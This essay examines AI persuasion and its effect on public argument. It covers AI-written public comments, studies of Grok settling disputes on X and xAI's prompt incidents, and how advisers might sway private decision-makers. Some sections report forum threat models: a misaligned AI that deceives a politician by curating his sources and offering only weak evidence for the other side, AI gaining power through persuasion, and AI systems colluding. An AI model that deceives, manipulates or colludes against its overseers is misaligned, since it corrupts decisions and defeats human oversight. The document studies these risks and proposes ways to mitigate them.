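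Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). California adopted a law on AI in public comments in September 2026, partly in response to the air district case. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) specifies that an AI system is not a "member of the public" and prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part. People may still use AI to help them participate, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

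This exception protects people who have a disability or write poorly in English. But two civil liberties groups objected that officials have no reliable way to tell who used AI, and might question or ignore honest people. If CiviClick's denial is true, the new prohibition would not have covered the air district emails even if they were all forged, though other laws against impersonation might have.

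**Ignoring volume**, as federal law allows, would make forgeries and mass mailings pointless as a show of numbers. An official would read for facts and arguments, and count a thousand identical letters as one. But a tenant who can say only that she can't afford a new heater would have less influence than a company with lawyers and engineers, even though her letter matters partly because many others are in the same position.

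AI can also flood a process that considers only substance. A British service called Objector finds grounds for objecting to planning applications and writes the letters. An agency that must answer each new point could face thousands of plausible ones. Some federal agencies already use AI to sort comments, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). But the law requires reasoned decisions, and officials may be unable to explain how the software reached its results.

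Random panels would give a better estimate of public opinion than any number of letters. If the district chose 1,000 residents at random and all of them answered, the measured share opposing the rules would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points, even in a population of 17 million. A smaller panel could hear from the district, the gas company and residents before giving its view, much as Athenian jurors heard both sides. An organiser could still try to influence the members but could not choose them.

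Many people would decline to serve on a panel, so the district would have to pay members and check that those who accepted resembled the population. Whoever wrote the questions could also influence the answers. A panel gives equal weight to someone who barely cares and someone whose child has asthma, and residents outside it have no say in its conclusions. They could still write to the board, which could use their letters to learn how the rules would affect them and rely on the panel to estimate how many people objected.

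## Asking a chatbot to settle public arguments on X

On X, formerly Twitter, anyone who doubts a claim can reply to the post, tag Grok, and ask "is this true?" Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in about a minute in the same thread, where the person who made the claim and everyone else can read it. xAI also owns X, so the same company controls both the platform and the chatbot that users ask to settle arguments there.

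The practice began in March 2025, when X let users call Grok into any conversation. It could change the norms of public argument about who may settle a factual dispute and what counts as settling it. The practice isn't clearly a norm itself in the full sense, because the research on it doesn't show that users think others *ought* to ask.

### What an answer does in a thread

In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025 and found that users often treated the chatbot as an arbiter in political disputes. In one conversation, a user asked Grok which of the Nigerian politicians Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi and Atiku Abubakar it would vote for, based only on their competence, capacity and credibility. Grok narrowly favoured Obi, citing his "cleaner record". Another user wrote that anybody who couldn't appreciate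 "this" was an enemy of the nation, but didn't explain what "this" was.

The asker got a verdict from a speaker with no obvious party loyalty, on grounds the asker had chosen. The question covered only three personal qualities, which left out the candidates' policies, and Grok answered within that limit. The asker supplied the premises and left Grok to draw the conclusion, unlike Aristotle's speaker, who relied on the audience to supply a premise.

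A Tinubu supporter could dispute the facts, or ask Grok about something else, such as experience in office, and perhaps get a different winner. Onlookers got a conclusion without having to read either side's case.

*Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) presents evidence that users who call in Grok to correct a claim also avoid some of the abuse that comes from confronting the poster directly.

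Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that the median reply from Grok in spring 2025 had 44 views and no likes. Migliarini and colleagues compared replies within the same conversations and estimated that Grok's drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's. The gap in replies is hard to interpret. People may have stopped arguing because Grok's verdict settled the matter, or because they saw no point in answering a machine.

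### Who asks, and about whom

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to two rival chatbots that answer on X, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. A later version of the study puts the total at about 1.56 million. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to classify 169,137 exchanges in many languages and labelled 17.8% of them as requests for verification.

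In Bobek and colleagues' data, 77% of users had asked Grok only once. This may understate regular use, because the researchers drew a random sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked every week could easily appear only once.

According to Renault and colleagues, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate.

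Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts in their final sample and called 51.4% of them true. So when people doubt a post, Grok is about as likely to call it true as false. The public seems to expect this, since the median guess was between 45% and 54% when Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok answers "true".

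Some requests to Grok are meant to mock the person who posted. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify the requests, and it labeled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question.

### Agreement with fact-checkers and across party lines

Renault and colleagues first compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64%. In the later version, which used 188 posts and three hired professionals, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%.

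Fact-checkers who disagree can't all be right, so these numbers don't mean that Grok was wrong about 42% of the time. In the later comparison, Grok was about as close to a professional's verdict as another professional would have been. But a flaw in Grok can affect its answers to everyone who asks, while a human fact-checker's mistake is limited to the claims that person checks.

The verdict also depends on which bot the user tags. Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts both rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. Grok is particularly unreliable about breaking news. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists false answers about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, though he thinks Grok's assessments may be right more often than not across many posts.

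An arbiter can settle a dispute only if the losing side accepts the verdict. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew a verdict came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which did not happen when the verdict was attributed to Perplexity.

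In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how much less persuasive a chatbot is when people think it is partisan. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from material favouring the opposing party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians.

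Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with this warning. Participants who read it wrote more and argued back rather than dismissing the chatbot. Nearly three-quarters of the effect survived, which a defender of the power account can fairly cite, but a short message removed the rest without any change to the model.

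### Speed against agreement

Community Notes, X's older checking system, displays a volunteer's note on a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which takes time. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok answered after a median of 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note.

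X also never displays a Community Note confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample, and other users saw none of them beneath the posts. So someone who wrongly doubts a true claim can get a public confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

Grok may be drawing people away from the older Community Notes system. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to project participation in Community Notes without it. In the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests all fell below the projection.

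Other changes on X could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that how often users called Grok to a post had no clear relation to whether the post later received a helpful note, so Grok's answers don't seem to stop volunteers from working on particular posts. Some volunteers may still have left because the effort seemed less necessary, in which case Grok weakened a norm of collective checking simply by being faster.

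### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Space Daily reported that when one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly, then turned to the supposed genocide, which Musk had accused South African leaders of promoting. A question about a baseball player's salary produced a similar reply, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many of these answers were later deleted.

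xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives along with each question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that an xAI employee had made it. The company promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it didn't say what had happened to those responsible. Grok had already told one user that its creators had instructed it to discuss the topic. That fits xAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because chatbots can describe their own instructions wrongly.

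In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated its published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI instead blamed a code update on the night of 7 July, which it said had accidentally restored old instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts and had been live for 16 hours (*Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, Engadget, 2025). Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

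The new instruction, the old ones and provocative users could all have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much each did. xAI published the revised prompt, so anyone can read the instructions, but the prompt alone wouldn't reveal a faulty code update like the one the company blamed.

A third problem arose that month without a rogue employee or a faulty update. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's admission that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

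Users' habits and standards can't have changed much in the early hours of 14 May, and the company attributed the new answers to the prompt, not to a more persuasive model. As with German radio in January 1933, the change came from who controlled the source rather than from persuasive power or norms.

Both Grok incidents were easy to notice because the answers were irrelevant or outrageous. A change that biased Grok's answers only on close questions would be much harder to detect, especially on posts where professional fact-checkers disagree.

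### Limits on the supplier

Even an owner may struggle to make a chatbot take a consistent political line. Musk complained that after several hours of trying to correct Grok through its prompt, there was still "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). Mantzarlis found in 2026 that Grok still relied on sources Musk had disparaged, including Wikipedia and Reuters. In one of Migliarini and colleagues' conversations, one of Grok's replies criticised Musk's own platform, stating that X's compliance with Turkish orders to restrict accounts aligned with "Erdogan's censorship goals".

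The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay Hvylya summarises, thinks competition restrains AI companies. Musk can post falsehoods to admirers with few consequences, but a chatbot that did the same would lose users, and AI companies want customers of every political persuasion.

This works only if users notice unreliable answers, and participants in the persuasion trials did not. Competition might even favor slanted chatbots if people choose the one that suits their party. The split between Grok's users and Perplexity's suggests some may already do so.

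### McKenna and the stock of arguments

The philosopher Robin McKenna is concerned with a broader kind of control. In *Sophistry on Steroids?* (*AI & Society*, 2025), McKenna argues that persuasive AI could let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the set of arguments people use to discuss important moral, political and social issues.

The danger exists even if AI is no more persuasive than people. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each discuss a new tax with ten neighbours, using whatever arguments they find convincing. Now suppose a chatbot talks to the same 10,000 people instead, is exactly as persuasive, and mostly repeats the same five arguments. Average opinion shifts by the same amount, but people hear a narrower range of arguments. Whoever influenced the chatbot's choice of those five has also influenced what people can say to one another afterwards.

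McKenna considered AI roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. Hackenburg and colleagues have since shown that it is more persuasive than experts in typed conversation. This makes the worry about a dominant supplier more serious, because the supplier's arguments would also persuade more of the people who heard them.

A chatbot could also widen the range of arguments people know. Someone whose friends all agree on an issue might learn the best opposing argument from Grok. The studies of Grok count verdicts and requests, not arguments, so they can't show whether that range is narrowing. A better test would be to ask people to list the arguments they know on an issue before and after several months of using a chatbot, and count how many different ones the whole group listed each time.

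Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, cites Grok's answers as sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found 232 citations of Grok's posts on X and 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users had shared. In one of these conversations, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok warned that some of the dirt was speculative, but a claim from its answer appeared near the beginning of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article.

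These citations are a small part of Grokipedia, which cites X about 40,000 more times than Wikipedia does. But they show how one user's leading question can produce a claim that the encyclopedia presents to everyone else as fact, with a footnote. Another chatbot could then cite the encyclopedia.

### Moral vocabulary, wording and standards

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) extends the concern from arguments to the language people use to express their values. It draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people work out which norms they can accept by reasoning with others who can also change their minds. A chatbot supplies moral language but doesn't take part in this kind of reasoning, because it can't question its developers' guidelines.

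Monti fears what he calls *linguistic value capture*. In ordinary value capture, a concept from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, an institution's ready-made statement of a value replaces a person's own subtler understanding. For example, a student who came to university to learn may end up caring only about grades. A chatbot could do this more subtly than a grade does, because it can adapt its moral language to each user. Monti argues that if companies or governments chose that language, they would have unaccountable power over how citizens think.

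Monti is arguing about a risk, and some of his own evidence weakens the argument. He cites research in which the values that models express vary erratically with language and context. A model that changes its moral vocabulary from one prompt to the next is poorly suited to spreading a single vocabulary. Monti responds that the same flexibility lets developers impose a perspective, but Musk's difficulties suggest that this is harder than it sounds. Users can also impose a perspective. In the Nigerian conversation, the user, not Grok, introduced the words "competence" and "credibility".

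People might also adopt a chatbot's words without changing how they argue. Someone who starts saying "delve into" instead of "look into" still accepts the same reasons as before. Moral vocabulary matters more, because calling a tax a "burden" raises different questions from calling it a "contribution". But two people who both say "burden" may still demand very different evidence that the tax does harm. A standard of argument changes when people begin to accept or reject different reasons, for instance if "Grok says it's true" settles a dispute that once required a document, and counting words can't detect that change.

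There are some signs of lower standards on X. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. People keep asking Grok despite this. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute has spent years teaching people to leave a post and look for reliable sources elsewhere. In Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, he says he now sees the opposite. But many people who ask Grok might otherwise have checked nothing, and a poorly sourced answer may be better than no check at all.

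### If models help to make the norms

These possibilities could undermine the distinction between norms and power. If chatbots influence what people accept as a reason, then explaining an outcome by norms may be an indirect way of explaining it by AI. AI's power to persuade also depends on norms. DiGiuseppe and Robison changed only what people believed about ChatGPT, and its measured persuasive power fell.

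An example shows how serious the difficulty is. Suppose that an AI arbiter moves the opinions of those who consult it by 2 points, and 10% of adults consult it. Average opinion shifts by 0.2 points. Some years later, it moves people by 4 points and 40% consult it, because asking has become normal. The shift is now 1.6 points, an increase of 1.4:

| What changes | Calculation | Added shift, in points |
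|---|---|---|
| Only persuasive power | (4 − 2) × 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Only the habit of asking | 2 × (0.40 − 0.10) | 0.6 |
| The extra effect of both together | (4 − 2) × (0.40 − 0.10) | 0.6 |

Neither cause alone accounts for the last 0.6 points. If the chatbot persuaded people to consult it, then some of the 0.6 points attributed to the habit of asking also came from its persuasive power.

The objection therefore rules out treating norms and power as independent forces whose shares add up to the whole. The two can still be compared over a short period, when one of them stays roughly fixed. Over a longer period, the objection makes the third test question, whether the episode changed the norms, the most important, and the answer has to include how they changed.

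Persuasion probably had little to do with why people on X began asking Grok to settle arguments. xAI had made Grok available in every thread, and it answered in a minute when volunteers took hours. Persuasion may matter more to whether people keep asking and believe the answers. X could learn more by disabling Grok for a random group of users for several months, then comparing how often they and other users linked to sources, changed their minds or left a doubtful claim unchallenged.

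## Persuading a few decision-makers in private

When someone asks Grok to settle an argument on X, anyone reading the thread can dispute the answer. A minister who asks an AI adviser which port to expand may be the only person who sees the reply. The same goes for an executive weighing a merger, or for the staff of an AI laboratory deciding whether a new model is safe to release. If an AI set out to mislead them, nobody else would see its argument or argue against it. This case is hypothetical, but it favours the power account more than any of the real cases do.

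One reason is that a private adviser may need to talk to only one or two people, while a chatbot has to talk to much of a country to shift average opinion by a point. If two members of the South Coast air board had changed sides, the board would have adopted rules affecting 17 million people.

Public norms also work mainly through other people. An opponent supplies the facts a speaker left out, onlookers compare the two arguments, and they stop trusting a speaker who is caught lying. None of this happens if nobody else hears the advice. The adviser doesn't have to break a norm to be heard either, because people expect ministers to take advice.

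Private persuasion has sometimes achieved what public persuasion could not. Selb and Munzert detected no effect of Hitler's speeches in most elections. The Nazis' votes had made Hitler worth appointing, but he became chancellor in January 1933 only after Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, and a few others whom President Hindenburg trusted talked the president into appointing him.

### A slight advantage, used many times

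*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about AI more capable than any human, argues that such a system could take power with only a small advantage over the best human persuaders. The author recalls a debate with a friend who thought power works like an efficient market. The friend said that software can be secure one minute and hacked the next, but that people notice and push back when somebody is gaining power over them. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had gained power with only human abilities. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who made progress.

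In this argument, the number of attempts matters more than the advantage in skill. Suppose a human persuader has a 2% chance of winning over any given official. The chance of winning over at least one official out of *n* is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For ten officials, this is about 18%. An AI with a 3% chance per official would raise it to 26%. But the less persuasive human would have an 87% chance if they could approach a hundred officials.

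The calculation assumes that each official decides alone. If the first one to refuse warns the others, persuading them becomes much harder, which is roughly what the friend meant by pushing back. The historical examples also include only people who succeeded. The author concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, but replies that an AI could also wait for a crisis.

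The author expects the heads of AI companies to be the first targets and easy to persuade, because they already believe that AI will turn out well and are fond of what they have built. An AI that persuaded one of them could reach the company's users and the software its models write. The author is speculating about these executives' character, and the post offers no evidence that they are easier to persuade than anyone else.

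### Trust earned by useful work

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, makes a different argument about misaligned AIs, meaning those whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The author thinks people will have good reasons to believe such a system, because it will have been right so often, and that it is therefore a mistake to imagine it as a salesman.

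In the post's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to stop trusting a longtime adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says the adviser is disloyal. Over the following month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes an AI-assisted report on the adviser's bad record, and angry emails arrive about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the AI picks the weakest it can find. The same AI has influenced all of the sources that seem to agree.

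The AI in this story needs a good record and control over what the politician reads, but it doesn't need to argue better than a person could. Checking its claims also takes time, and the author expects politicians who distrust their AI to lose to rivals who move faster. Adoption has already begun. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

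A commenter replied that AI would probably be in the same position as human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. Democracies have survived these advisers. The author answered that a human adviser can rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that those decision-makers still did most of the important thinking themselves. The commenter agreed that very capable systems would make it tempting to defer on every question, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem.

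The disagreement over the name affects how to test the two accounts. If an AI's message changes what a minister believes, that is persuasion in the sense used here, whether the minister was convinced by the argument or by the AI's track record. But a trial in which strangers chat for 14 minutes can't measure trust that takes months to build. A system that did poorly against champion debaters might still be very influential after a year of reliable work. Its influence would also depend on whether the norms of the minister's office allow "the AI recommends it" as a sufficient reason.

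### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

An AI could harm even people who reason carefully. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that within our lifetimes AI will become far more persuasive than humans, and argues that it may not become reliably truthful. If both happen, people lose some of their justification for believing what arguments have convinced them of.

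The odds that a claim is true, after someone hears a convincing argument for it, are

odds before × P(convincing argument if true) ÷ P(convincing argument if false)

Suppose a human adviser can find a convincing argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Hearing a convincing argument from the adviser then triples the odds that the claim is true. If an AI can find one for 99% of claims of either kind, hearing it leaves the odds unchanged. Philosophers call this *undercutting defeat*. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it can no longer tell the wall's colour from its appearance, though it may still be red.

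The paper also warns of motivated reasoning. A minister who already wants to close a hospital, for example, could ask an AI for the best case for closing it and get an excellent one.

A minister can have other grounds for belief, such as a figure they have checked or the adviser's record. But a record is weak protection against an adviser that lies selectively. An AI that gave 999 sound recommendations and then a false one on the question most important to its goals would have been right 99.9% of the time. The paper's main conclusion also concerns what people are *entitled* to believe. People may stay convinced after they lose that entitlement, so the loss could be serious without anyone noticing.

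### Doubts about superhuman persuasion

Some sceptics in these forum debates have argued that AI will remain a poor persuader because it gets almost no practice on live people. Models learn about humans mostly by reading, which may teach them to predict what people will do but not how to change it. Developers would have to hire huge numbers of people for models to practise on, or let models practise on one another. Another commenter expected superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution has shaped human minds to persuade.

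The 2026 trials weaken both replies, because AI out-persuaded human experts in them. The trials used only typed conversation, but much advice to officials is also typed.

A third reply is that strong persuasion works only on some people. Cult leaders and con artists transform a few people's lives, but they usually need deception to do it, and most people resist them. Charles Manson, as one commenter pointed out, used drugs and power games as well as words. The trials only partly weaken this reply. AI won over too many opponents of the proposals for its effect to be confined to a few suggestible people. But the participants had nothing at stake, unlike an official who dismisses a friend or signs an order to attack, and no trial has tested decisions like those.

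The effects in the trials also faded, which would matter less in private. An official may need to stay persuaded only until a meeting ends, rather than until election day as voters do, and an adviser who is there every morning can renew the effect. The official's limited time is a better defence. A minister who reads only one-page briefs sets a limit much like the cap on length and speed that removed AI's lead over coached debaters, though this limit helps less if AI writes the briefs of everyone else in the room.

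The trials do not test the last reply, which holds that mass persuasion is powerful because people enforce beliefs on one another and pass them on. People can do this even with norms that nobody set out to spread. Each participant in the trials talked alone, without friends or colleagues who had just heard the same thing. A minister whom an AI has persuaded in private still has to win over officials, a party and perhaps a parliament, who may not share the new belief.

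Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting project AI 2027, described in 2020 how a persuader might get around this. Kokotajlo considered persuasion tools such as personalised news feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise one side on how to persuade the other. Ideological movements could use these tools to win over outsiders and to make their own members harder to convert. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But larger movements have more money and data to improve theirs, so Kokotajlo expected fewer and stronger ideologies, with less disagreement inside each. Kokotajlo thought that science and business, unlike religion and politics, tend towards the truth in the long run.

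Kokotajlo expected the change to be gradual and modest, and put the chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment at 5%. One supporting reason was that tools would learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. In the 2025 trials, personal information made little difference, but a second model trained to pick persuasive replies helped considerably.

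Kokotajlo argues that persuasive power has its largest effects by strengthening norms. If supporters of an ideology have used persuasion tools on a minister's party and staff, those colleagues will punish the minister for doubting it, so advisers don't have to keep arguing for it.

### Norms for advice behind closed doors

Even without a public audience, many institutions expect a decision-maker to get a second opinion before an irreversible step, write down reasons, hear somebody argue the other side, and keep out advisers who have a stake in the result. Evidence is mixed on whether these norms restrain human advisers, and AI changes how each norm works.

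A second opinion is valuable only if it is independent. Suppose three advisers would each miss a particular false claim 30% of the time. If they check it separately, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they all ask the same AI, they will tend to miss it together, and the figure stays near 30%. The politician in the forum example had this problem, and speaking to the adviser in person would have been a better check than reading another report.

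Asking a rival AI might help. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends setting up systems with conflicting goals so that they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one system coordinate. The author isn't confident that this would work. The systems might collude, or a politician who watched them disagree might just believe the one they preferred. Today's chatbots also disagree for reasons other than deception, as Grok and Perplexity do about posts on X, so a minister who consulted two systems would often know that one was wrong but not which.

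Written reasons allow a successor, a court or an auditor to examine a decision later. But if an AI writes a minister's reasons, they are weak evidence that the minister thought the decision through. A record of the minister's conversation with the AI would be better evidence. Such a record is easier to get from an AI than from a human adviser, because a government can require the system to keep every word, while an adviser can talk to the minister on a walk and leave no record.

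In 1964 and 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued inside the US government against widening the Vietnam War. President Johnson listened to Ball but widened the war. A single case can't show how often dissent works, but this one shows that a leader can follow the norm of hearing adversarial advice without gaining much from it. Hearing the other side may even make a leader more confident.

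Experimental evidence suggests that when advisers have a stake in the result, disclosing it is a poor substitute for *recusal*, which means taking no part in the decision. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high gave inflated advice. When they had to disclose this interest, they inflated their advice further, and their listeners didn't discount it enough to compensate.

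A government that followed this norm of recusal would not let a company's model advise it on regulating that company. On AI policy in general, the norm would rule out every commercial model, since each one's maker has something to gain. Recusal would not protect against a system with aims of its own that nobody knows about.

Researchers could test these norms by giving each official in a simulated crisis an AI adviser with a hidden aim. They would vary how persuasive the adviser was and require a random half of the officials to consult a person who had not used it. If the requirement changed more decisions than differences in the adviser's persuasiveness did, norms would be the stronger influence even in private.

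### How companies and the EU treat persuasion

OpenAI at first took the approach that the power account suggests. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models for severe dangers, listed persuasion among the abilities to track. The definition of the top level, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. It covered only what the model could do, not the listener's surroundings.

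OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks. OpenAI said it would deal with it through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objected that including persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

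The new approach is closer to the norms account, because it restricts what people may use a model for rather than how persuasive the model may become. It suits public campaigns better than private advice. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. A slow change in public opinion might not meet the last one, since opponents have time to answer, but a minister's decision to start a war would.

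Manipulation has since returned in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among four kinds of severe risk, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. OpenAI defines no danger levels for it, calls its approach exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring can catch a network of fake accounts, but it is much less likely to catch one misleading answer among thousands of good ones in a minister's private conversations. The older framework remains in force for other dangers, and in August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to hacking.

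Google DeepMind announced a threshold for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), five months after OpenAI dropped its own. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory too. It has tested models on human participants to measure how well the models manipulate people and how readily they try (Google DeepMind, 2026).

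The threshold is based on the power account, but the precautions attached to it are partly based on the norms account. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, citing the slow onset of harm and the "viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. Those defences are mostly public. Google DeepMind also says in the framework that small or private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. That is reasonable for propaganda, but not for an AI adviser to a single cabinet.

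Google DeepMind's framework requires precautions against misuse only when the company releases a model externally. Its own staff fall under separate rules for high-risk internal use. Those rules apply when a model can evade oversight or speed up AI research, but the ability to persuade the people overseeing it does not trigger them.

Of these texts, only the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explicitly covers the private case. The chapter, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation as distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The code lists a model's capacity to persuade, its number of users and the vulnerability of the society around it as sources of risk, so it draws on both accounts.

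The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomed the mention of manipulation but found the wording too vague to protect elections and civic participation. For private advice, a more basic problem is that the code covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. An older model that a minister had come to trust through years of useful work might have more influence than a new one, and the code might not apply to it.
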